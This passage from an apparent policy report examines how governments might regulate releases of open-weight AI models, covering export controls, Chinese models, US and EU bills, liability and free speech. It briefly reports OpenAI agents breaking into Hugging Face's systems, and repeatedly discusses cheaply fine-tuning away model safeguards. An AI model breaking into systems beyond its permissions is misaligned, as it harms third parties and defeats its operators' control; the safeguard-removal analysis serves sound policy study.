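The count is much less certain for biology. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel note in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in mid-2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biological knowledge. GLM-5.2 has the same general ability as a closed model released several months after those disclosures. It also scored 91% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, about the same as Opus 4.8. So the leading open models have probably passed the level that first worried closed developers.

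This evidence supports only a "probably". Exam questions are a weak guide to whether a model can help someone in a laboratory, and CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how readily and fully it answered sensitive questions, not whether the answers were right. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are the best public evidence on the other side, but they date from August 2025, and open models have improved much since then. A regulator would have to run worst-case evaluations of current open models to know how many its rule would stop.

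### Kimi K3 and the American reaction

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published joint tests showing that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. This was much like a pre-release test, since two governments examined a foreign model before anyone could download it, but neither had the power to delay the release of the weights.

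Officials in Washington were more concerned with how Moonshot had caught up. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of having access to Nvidia chips covered by US export controls, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, judged it almost certain that the administration would add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. Technology companies replied with their open letter against restrictions, and Dario Amodei asked for tighter chip controls alongside his safety tests. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that by September Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open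 models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. These measures concern competition, theft and the supply of chips, and none would require safeguards to survive tampering.

The Decoder also offers an explanation for K3's poor hacking scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have seen few examples of that skill. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones. But this is conjecture, and K3.1 Pro closed much of the gap within months.

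### When the same weights are a download away

Critics argue that a national rule stops only the people who obey it. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights are "shared globally in minutes" and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models already come from China, naming GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

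People also use open models heavily. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI sold to software developers at the end of March. That total doesn't show what share of the tokens came from Chinese models. Market share matters for arguments about dependence and influence, but much less for arguments about danger, because an attacker needs only one copy of one good model.

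The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026 were a small test of whether other suppliers would replace a restricted model. According to Lawfare, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 within days and marketed it as a model that any business could download and run regardless of borders. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the government's later reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere.

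The episode supports that conclusion only partly. Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards before the government relented, so the controls achieved something. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was also worse at hacking than either Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which were both already on sale. Ordinary customers had an alternative in June, but GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking ability that had alarmed the government.

This is why some supporters of restrictions say that the first release at each level still matters. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A delay of a few months is therefore worth having, at least against hacking. But a rule produces a delay only if it binds whoever would otherwise publish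 first. When Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher general score, had already been available for 27 days. Blocking Ergo would have given defenders little extra time, unless it was better than Kimi at something dangerous. That is possible, since general scores can be poor predictors of hacking ability, as happened with K3.

Governments can also regulate the companies that run models for others. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion weights. They would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory even if compressed to half a byte each. An ordinary computer has far less than that, so most people will use the model through a hosting company that can screen their requests. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends focusing on such companies over export controls. Screening should stop many casual misusers, but a criminal group can avoid it by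 renting the machines and running the model itself. The expense is unlikely to deter such a group. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Can restriction make things worse?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further, arguing that restricting access may increase the danger. Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wrote it with poorer countries in mind. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the processors that AI needs, and the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power. Countries that cannot train a strong model can still download one. If that supply stops and nothing replaces it, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers beyond the reach of Western regulators, where oversight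 is weakest.

Gomes's evidence is about evasion in general, rather than published weights. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisations had forbidden. An employee who switches to a forbidden chatbot escapes the employer's supervision, but someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine was already unsupervised. A tamper-resistance requirement would therefore drive less activity out of sight than Gomes suggests. His point about access holds up better, although countries could still download everything below the threshold.

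Gomes thinks restriction would keep more users where someone can audit them if it were combined with monitored, subsidised cloud access than if it were used alone. He would prefer, however, to publish weights widely and regulate through controls built into chips. He favours one design with a security processor in a tamper-proof casing, which would let a chip's owner prove, for example, that a training run was below a certain size without revealing its purpose. He would begin by logging large training runs, tying the most capable models to approved machines so that nobody can copy them freely, and making chips check in periodically with a licensing authority.

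Gomes's plan is meant to address the removal of safeguards, but its log of large training runs would probably not record such removal, which takes very little computing, as he stresses. He also accepts that chips without the features the plan relies on will stay in use for years. The plan would tie the most capable models to approved machines, which would end free downloading for much the same models that a tamper-resistance requirement would catch. Those models would not be open in the sense that the requirement's critics want to protect.

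### What export controls can reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, "but only at the right chokepoints". Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint in June. All use of its models went through them, so the company could obey the order by switching the models off, whereas nobody can switch off Kimi K3.1 Pro.

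Anyone anywhere can download a public file, so a control on open weights has to take effect before publication, and permission to export them is in practice permission to publish them. The Biden administration's export rule on model weights avoided this problem by covering only closed models. Just Security published an argument that open models would get past controls, and that governments should assess the risk of each model and choose a suitable form of release. A tamper-resistance requirement is one way of doing that, but like any licence to publish, it binds only developers whom the government can punish.

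Chip controls do affect foreign developers. They can slow a company's progress towards the next dangerous level, but they also slow its harmless work and have no effect on models it has already published. Some restricted chips also get past the controls. If Kratsios is right about Moonshot's chips, the company built the leading open model with hardware that the controls were supposed to keep from it.

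### Beijing's interests

The substitution argument depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish whatever they build, which the Chinese government has not promised. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping encouraged open source and called for AI to remain secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Webster reads the speech as a sign that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. In October, the government proposed new export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that the government could cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

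Such controls might serve commercial or diplomatic ends more than safety. Still, China has a clear interest in preventing biological attacks, because an engineered epidemic could kill people there no matter which country's model helped start it. It has less reason to worry about attacks on foreign companies' computers, so an agreement with the United States is easier to imagine for biology than for hacking.

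So far that interest has had little visible effect on the models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Z.ai also helped write a framework for deciding when to withhold weights, then released GLM-5.3 with no safeguards against hacking that Fasano and colleagues consider meaningful.

### A rule for American developers only

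If only the United States adopted a tamper-resistance requirement, Amazon would probably be the first company affected. Its model Ergo has the same general score as Claude Fable 5, whose hacking ability led to the June controls, so Ergo would at least need a worst-case evaluation. OpenAI and Meta would face the same test before publishing any model as strong. All three companies could keep selling hosted access.

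Some of Ergo's users would move to those hosted services. People who need to run a model on their own machines would move to Kimi or GLM, unless a smaller American model was good enough. Relying on these Chinese models would create problems besides misuse. Lawfare compares Chinese open models with the telephone networks that Chinese companies built abroad, citing Ethiopia, which needed years and a second supplier, also Chinese, to regain some control of its network. The comparison is only partly fair, because a country can keep running a downloaded model even if the supplier cuts it off. It would still depend on that supplier for the next version.

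A calculation with invented numbers shows what happens to the total risk. Let the expected yearly harm from misuse of open models be 100, of which foreign models account for 80 and American models for 20. After the rule,

> total harm = (80 × f) + (20 × s × k)

Here f is the fraction of the foreign models' harm that remains, s is the share of American-model misuse that moves to foreign models, and k is how harmful that misuse is after the move compared with before.

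| | No rule | Optimistic case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | | f = 0.75, s = 0.5, k = 1 | f = 1, s = 1, k = 1.25 |
| Harm from existing misuse of foreign models | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Harm from people who would have used American models | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 105 |

In the optimistic case, half of the people misusing American models give up, and the Chinese government or Chinese developers follow the American example and become more careful. In the pessimistic case, nothing changes abroad, every misuser switches to foreign models, and those models help them more readily. The last assumption is reasonable for unskilled people who use a model as released, but less so for experts, who would remove the safeguards from American and foreign models alike.

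Two-thirds of the improvement in the optimistic case comes from the change abroad. Without it, the total would fall only to 90, and even if everyone who misuses American models gave up, it would fall no further than 80. Defenders of an American rule therefore need a reason to think other countries will follow. Hedlin instead wants Washington to compete by making safer open-weight models a national priority. The two policies are compatible if American developers can build strong models that pass the test or stay below the threshold, for example by filtering biological data. They would then keep publishing, and fewer users would have reason to switch.

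The value of s also depends on the danger. Many opportunistic hackers might not bother to find and set up a foreign model, so for them s could be well below 1. For a group determined to make a biological weapon, s is zero until an equally capable foreign model exists, then close to 1 because the group would make the effort to switch. An American rule would therefore do the most good if an American company were about to publish the first open model that could substantially help such a group, and very little once a Chinese company had published one.

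## What laws and bills say about releasing weights

No American law in force requires developers to show that a model's safeguards survive tampering before they publish its weights. The closest equivalent is in a voluntary European code of practice. Several bills would have a similar effect indirectly, by forbidding releases that carry too much risk or by holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models. To apply such a rule to an open-weight model, a court would have to consider what the model can do after fine-tuning. A dangerous model would then need tamper-resistant safeguards to comply, even if the law didn't mention them.

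### SB 1047 and the shutdown argument

The first major dispute over whether a bill would effectively ban open-weight models concerned California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. No open model had reached that scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest well-known open release that summer, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the computing threshold.

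Critics focused on a requirement that developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown". An early version of the bill defined this to include all copies of a model and all models derived from it, which many read as covering copies on other people's computers. No publisher of weights could comply with that, however good its safeguards were. Wiener replied that he had never meant the requirement to apply to models outside their developer's control, and he resolved the objection by amending the bill to cover only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The House "kill switch" bill of July 2026 would need similar wording to avoid the same problem.

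A less famous clause came much closer to requiring tamper resistance. It forbade a developer to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative such as a fine-tuned copy, would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless the fine-tuning took more than $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations, in which case whoever did it took over the developer's duties.

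This division of responsibility in effect set an attack budget. A developer would have had to consider what someone could do to its model with thousands of times the roughly $200 of computing that researchers have spent attacking the most durable safeguards.

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, objected in August 2024 that the original developer would be held responsible for other people's misuse. Wiener replied that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law. He also softened the bill that month. The new version required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, instead of the earlier "reasonable assurance", and reduced the attorney general's power to sue before anyone had been hurt.

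The claim that the bill would have banned open-weight models was wrong about the models of 2024, because the bill covered none of them, but it was closer to the truth about later ones. If a model would help someone kill thousands of people once its refusals were removed, and removing them took only a weekend, a developer could hardly call the risk of publishing it reasonable. The developer could lawfully have published such a model only with safeguards that withstood attempts to remove them. But "reasonable" also left room for argument about how much the model added to what people could already do, and the outcome would have depended on a court's judgment rather than a test score.

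Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. This objection concerns the capability threshold and does not resolve the dispute about open weights.

### What California requires now

A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also by Wiener. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the technology industry had lobbied to weaken the bill and that safety and liability provisions were traded away. The new law has no counterpart to the earlier bill's clause about unreasonable risk from derivatives.

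SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law doesn't stop a company from publishing weights after a bad test result, so it doesn't require tamper resistance, directly or in effect.

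California law could make a voluntary promise binding, because a large developer must follow its own published framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework committed it to release weights only after outside teams had failed to fine-tune away the safeguards, the state could enforce that commitment. A company could avoid this risk by leaving the commitment out of its framework.

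Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers. Such changes could bring in more open-weight developers, but adding a test of their safeguards would take new legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

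Other states have followed the same approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a bill that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

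### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, as Llama 3.1 405B was. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and mitigate the risks they find.

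The EU AI Act has no separate test for releasing weights, but its preamble says that compliance may be harder to ensure after an open-source release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce providers' duties under the Act with fines. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall order would come too late for weights that had already been published.

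The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use mitigations robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. They also agree to consider how they will distribute the model, which for an open release means assuming that attackers will have the weights. They may proceed only if they judge the remaining systemic risk acceptable.

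The EU code's provision is in substance a tamper-resistance requirement. It has a threshold, and evaluators are supposed to match the resources of the people likely to misuse the model, which roughly sets how much effort they should put into attacking it. But the code sets no common pass mark. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies them first, and the Commission's AI Office then reviews the result. The code could therefore require a lot or almost nothing, depending on how strict the AI Office is.

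Companies that don't sign the EU's code of practice can show that they comply with the AI Act in some other way. Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, refused to sign in July 2025. A company that refuses must still mitigate systemic risk, but it can argue that durable safeguards aren't the only acceptable way to do so.

Under Commission guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who uploads an uncensored copy will almost never have those duties. The rules therefore guarantee only one assessment, which the original developer makes before release.

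### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drafted in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on richer developers.

The bill counts publishing weights as deployment, which includes giving third parties a model to use, modify or copy. If a company already sells access to a model, later releasing its weights may also be a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill gives the release of weights as an example. The developer would have to publish a new report with the results of any risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" the release.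 The government might therefore learn about the release on the day it happened, too late for the report to prevent anything.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore meet the standard even if anyone could remove its safeguards.

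The bill does not make a favourable assessment a condition of release. It would fine a company for failing to hire an assessor, refusing it access or ignoring its report, but it has no specific fine for releasing a model that the assessor considers badly protected. An assessor that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The bill could restrict open weights through the Secretary's emergency powers, which would allow the Secretary to suspend or restrict a model's deployment on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines that phrase as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. Read literally, this would let the Secretary act on a foreseeable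 risk that exists today even if the disaster itself were not close, although a court might give "imminent" more of its ordinary meaning.

An emergency order could apply to particular "channels of access" and depend on whether "specified safeguards" are in place. The Secretary could therefore let a company keep selling hosted access to a model but forbid it to publish the weights until the model had safeguards that survived fine-tuning. Such an order would be a tamper-resistance requirement for that one model. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

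Orders would also apply to fine-tuned, pruned and merged versions of the model. But they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who had merely downloaded the weights would be free to keep using them. An order issued after publication could therefore do little more than stop the developer from distributing more copies.

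The bill also tells a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and large developers would have to comply with their frameworks. The Under Secretary could try to include a fine-tuning test for tamper resistance among those requirements. It is doubtful that the bill would allow an official to make passing the test a condition of release, since it leaves that decision to the developer.

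The July text also leaves two reporting requirements unclear for open-weight models. Developers must report "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of learning about it. If a company publishes a model under a licence that forbids removing its safeguards, it might have to report every uncensored copy it learns about. The bill also makes "loss of control" reportable but doesn't define it, and publishing weights is arguably a voluntary loss of control. Regulations could clarify both points.

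Congresswoman Lori Trahan has since produced a revised version without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the revised bill would let the government block dangerous models but has no binding federal safety standards. It also no longer overrides stronger state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July text, from Trahan's office, had listed California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace. States would therefore have more freedom under the new version to require tamper-resistant safeguards.

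### The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensed private organisations, not government staff, would do the testing.

This licence would amount to a tamper-resistance requirement if the examiners fine-tune an open-weight model before they decide, rather than testing it only while it still refuses harmful requests. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, although the administration's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

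House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

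In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said companies should "show they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use". That places the burden of proof on the developer, but nobody has yet written the standards that would determine what it has to prove.

Jacob Robinson, a critic of the draft, says it would require a license to publish weights and make developers liable for versions other people fine-tune later. The first charge fairly describes the draft's effect. A developer effectively needs permission to release a model if it must submit to government testing, meet government standards and risk a veto, and publishing weights is a form of release.

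Robinson's second charge is harder to support under the draft's liability rule as Hashim and colleagues summarise it. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This seems aimed at autonomous agents, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems. It probably wouldn't cover a criminal who fine-tunes a model to write ransomware and then uses it, because he intended the result. But if a small company fine-tunes an open model to run its accounts and the resulting agent breaks into a supplier's network, the action is unintended. Robinson's reading would then be right if the agent still counts as the original developer's model. Adding a sentence that assigns responsibility to whoever made the last substantial change would answer his objection, though Congress would have to decide how much change is substantial.

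### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), it would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act covers much the same harms, but under Anthropic's bill the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge.

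Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Other safety advocates agreed, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the draft.

The draft is far from the open-weight ban that Anthropic's critics suspect the company of wanting. To block a release, the government would have to find out about it in time, prepare a case and persuade a court that the risk was imminent. A developer with inconclusive test results could publish the weights. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, points out that the outcome will depend on the definitions, the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". If a judge accepted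 that a model posed an imminent risk whenever anyone could cheaply remove its safeguards, the draft would block many more releases than if the government had to identify a likely attacker.

Side by side, the texts differ most in who has to make the case.

| Text | What could stop a release of weights | Who has to make the case | Is tamper resistance required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 (vetoed) | Unreasonable risk from the model or its derivatives | The state, in a lawsuit | In effect, for very dangerous models |
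| SB 53 (in force) | Only the developer's own framework | Nobody, unless the developer breaks its framework | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force; the code is voluntary) | The developer's own risk assessment, or the Commission | The developer first | Yes in the code, without a common pass mark |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | An emergency order | The government | No, but an order could impose it |
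| MONITOR Act | Refusal of approval | The developer | Only if examiners attack the safeguards |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government standards or a veto | The developer, for the standards | Depends on the standards |
| Anthropic's draft | A court order | The government | No |

### How liability can do the work of a ban

A law can also discourage open releases without any test, threshold or licence, by making developers pay for harm that modified versions cause. Let v be what a company gains by publishing weights, q the probability that some version of the model leads to a successful claim, and D the damages. Ignoring legal costs, publishing makes business sense only if

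> v > q × D.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing the weights is worth $40 million to the company (v), that damages would be $10 billion (D), and that the chance of owing them is 1 in 100 (q). Expected damages are then $100 million, more than the release is worth, so the company keeps the weights private even though no official has forbidden their release. It might offer the same model as a hosted service, where monitoring and account suspensions reduce q to 1 in 2,000 and expected damages to $5 million.

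The break-even probability here is v / D, or 1 in 250. Safeguards durable enough to bring q below that would make publication worthwhile again. Liability for modified versions therefore sets an implicit standard for safeguards, which the company's lawyers and insurers apply in place of a regulator. If no available safeguard reduces q far enough, liability in effect bans that company from publishing the weights.

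A liability rule wouldn't affect every company equally. A start-up with $5 million can lose no more than that, so a 1 in 100 chance of being held liable means an expected loss of at most $50,000, and it may well publish its weights anyway. A foreign laboratory with no assets in the United States may face no effective liability at all. The rule would mostly deter wealthy American companies, which are also best able to pay for serious safety testing.

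Much depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, the developer pays whenever its model causes the specified kind of harm, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a developer that had thoroughly tested its safeguards by attacking them would have a defence. Negligence can still have a harsh result, because a jury might think a reasonable company would have kept the weights private. American courts often excuse a defendant when a stranger's deliberate crime comes between its conduct and the injury, but less readily when the crime was foreseeable. After years of published experiments on removing refusals, no developer could claim that their removal was unforeseeable.

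US legislators are proposing more AI liability, though not all of it concerns modified models. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft of September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In Europe, the proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules.

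Under the July FRONTIER text, licensed assessors would be immune from suits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct, but the developers whose models they assessed would not. A safe harbour, which shields people from liability if they meet stated conditions, could protect developers too. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes one for open weights. If the conditions included withstanding a fine-tuning attack, developers would gain legal protection by making their models tamper-resistant, but they could still release models without such safeguards at their own risk.

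Careful drafting can avoid some of the damage. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that many proposals assume one company builds a product, controls its distribution and governs what happens afterwards. Open-source developers in California pointed out where recent bills made this mistake and won changes that, in Slater's view, kept the safety aims intact. SB 1047's shutdown clause could have been corrected in the same way. Liability is harder to correct, because a victim needs someone to sue, and whoever removed the safeguards may be anonymous or unable to pay.

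### Whether weights are speech

Any American rule that stops a developer from publishing weights will probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules or orders that prevent publication instead of punishing it afterwards. The classic example is requiring a licence to publish.

The nearest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. According to Lawfare, export rules required him to get the State Department's permission, which it refused for both the program's source code and his academic paper. A federal district court held that both were speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules, and the full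 court never issued a ruling.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes from such cases that courts have consistently held code to be expressive speech, and that a restraint on publishing it must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The first claim is roughly right, but the second is wrong. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it. The court applied an intermediate test because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

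Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. People write source code in languages that other people can read, as the same Lawfare essay stresses. A training process produces weights, and a person learns nothing from reading through billions of them. A rival Lawfare essay argues that language models deserve the strongest protection because they model expressive activity, are made from human expression and produce more of it. That argument is stronger for a model's output than for its weights, though it is hard to suppress the weights without also suppressing some of what people would have said with them. No appeals court has settled whether weights are protected speech.

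The level of scrutiny a court applies determines what the government would have to prove. Under strict scrutiny, it would need a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Under intermediate scrutiny, an important interest would be enough, provided the rule didn't burden much more speech than necessary. Preventing a man-made epidemic satisfies the interest requirement of either test, so the argument would be about means. If no model above the threshold could meet the tamper-resistance requirement, the government would have to defend the rule as a prohibition and explain why screening by hosting companies or limited access for vetted researchers wouldn't be enough. Challengers could quote the Commerce Department, which exempted open models from its 2025 export rule because the benefits of publishing them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". Because the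 department said "currently", the government could still defend a different conclusion if it has new evidence about newer models.

Foreign models would matter here too. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case months later, after other publications had printed similar information. A restraint is hard to justify once it no longer prevents anything, and an American developer could make that argument whenever an equally dangerous Chinese model was available to download.

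Procedure may be the bigger obstacle. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing scheme because it lacked procedural protections. To stop a film, a censor must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof, any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide quickly. The Court has since held that permit schemes unrelated to content, such as those for large events in a public park, don't need all of these protections. A test of whether a model can help build a virus might be treated as related to content or not, because it measures what the model can do by examining what it will tell people about one subject.

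Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Including them is sensible, because a court might otherwise strike down the whole system just when a dangerous model was about to appear.

If the *Freedman* protections apply, they conflict with the central idea of a tamper-resistance requirement. Its defenders want the developer to carry the burden of proof and the weights to stay private until the evidence is clear. *Freedman* would put the burden on the government and set a deadline. Anthropic's draft fits *Freedman* best, because the government has to go to court before it can block anything. The July FRONTIER text fits it in part. The Secretary must justify an emergency order at a hearing, and a first order lapses after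 45 days at most, but in the meantime courts could review that order only on constitutional grounds. A licensing law with no deadline would be the most vulnerable to a *Freedman* challenge.

Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring developers to produce evidence while leaving the burden of proof with the government. A developer would have to attack its own safeguards, let outside teams do the same, and file the results some weeks before publishing the weights. The government would then have a fixed period to persuade a judge that the model was too dangerous to release. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer could publish. This approach would probably stand a much better chance in court than an open-ended licence.

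## Standards based on added risk

Another way for a regulator to handle open weights is to stop asking whether the safeguards will last. It can assume that someone will remove them, measure how dangerous the stripped model is, and allow the release if people can already get nearly as much help elsewhere. In the notation of the tamper-resistance requirement, a developer may release model M if

> a(M) − a₀ ≤ m

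Here a(M) is M's dangerous ability in a worst-case evaluation, a₀ is the baseline, meaning the most dangerous ability people can already obtain, and m is the increase the regulator will tolerate. A model with no durable safeguards can pass, so this rule does not amount to a ban on open-weight models. Whether a model passes depends heavily on a₀.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models, tools and published information already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method. Its 25 authors, mostly from universities and non-profit groups but also from Meta and Hugging Face, wanted to explain why researchers kept reaching opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example, an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause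 pandemics, but so can the internet, so whether the model is a danger depends on what the analyst compares it with.

Their method has six steps. The table shows how they applied it to two threats.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and who would carry it out | Lone hackers, small groups or states | Individuals or online groups, targeting acquaintances and public figures |
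| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Fine-tuned models depict specific people, and there are real victims |
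| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on a phone |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep their better access to tools | Models already released will stay in use |
| Result | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They considered those six insufficient on their own to show that open models had made society less safe, but did not call them wrong.

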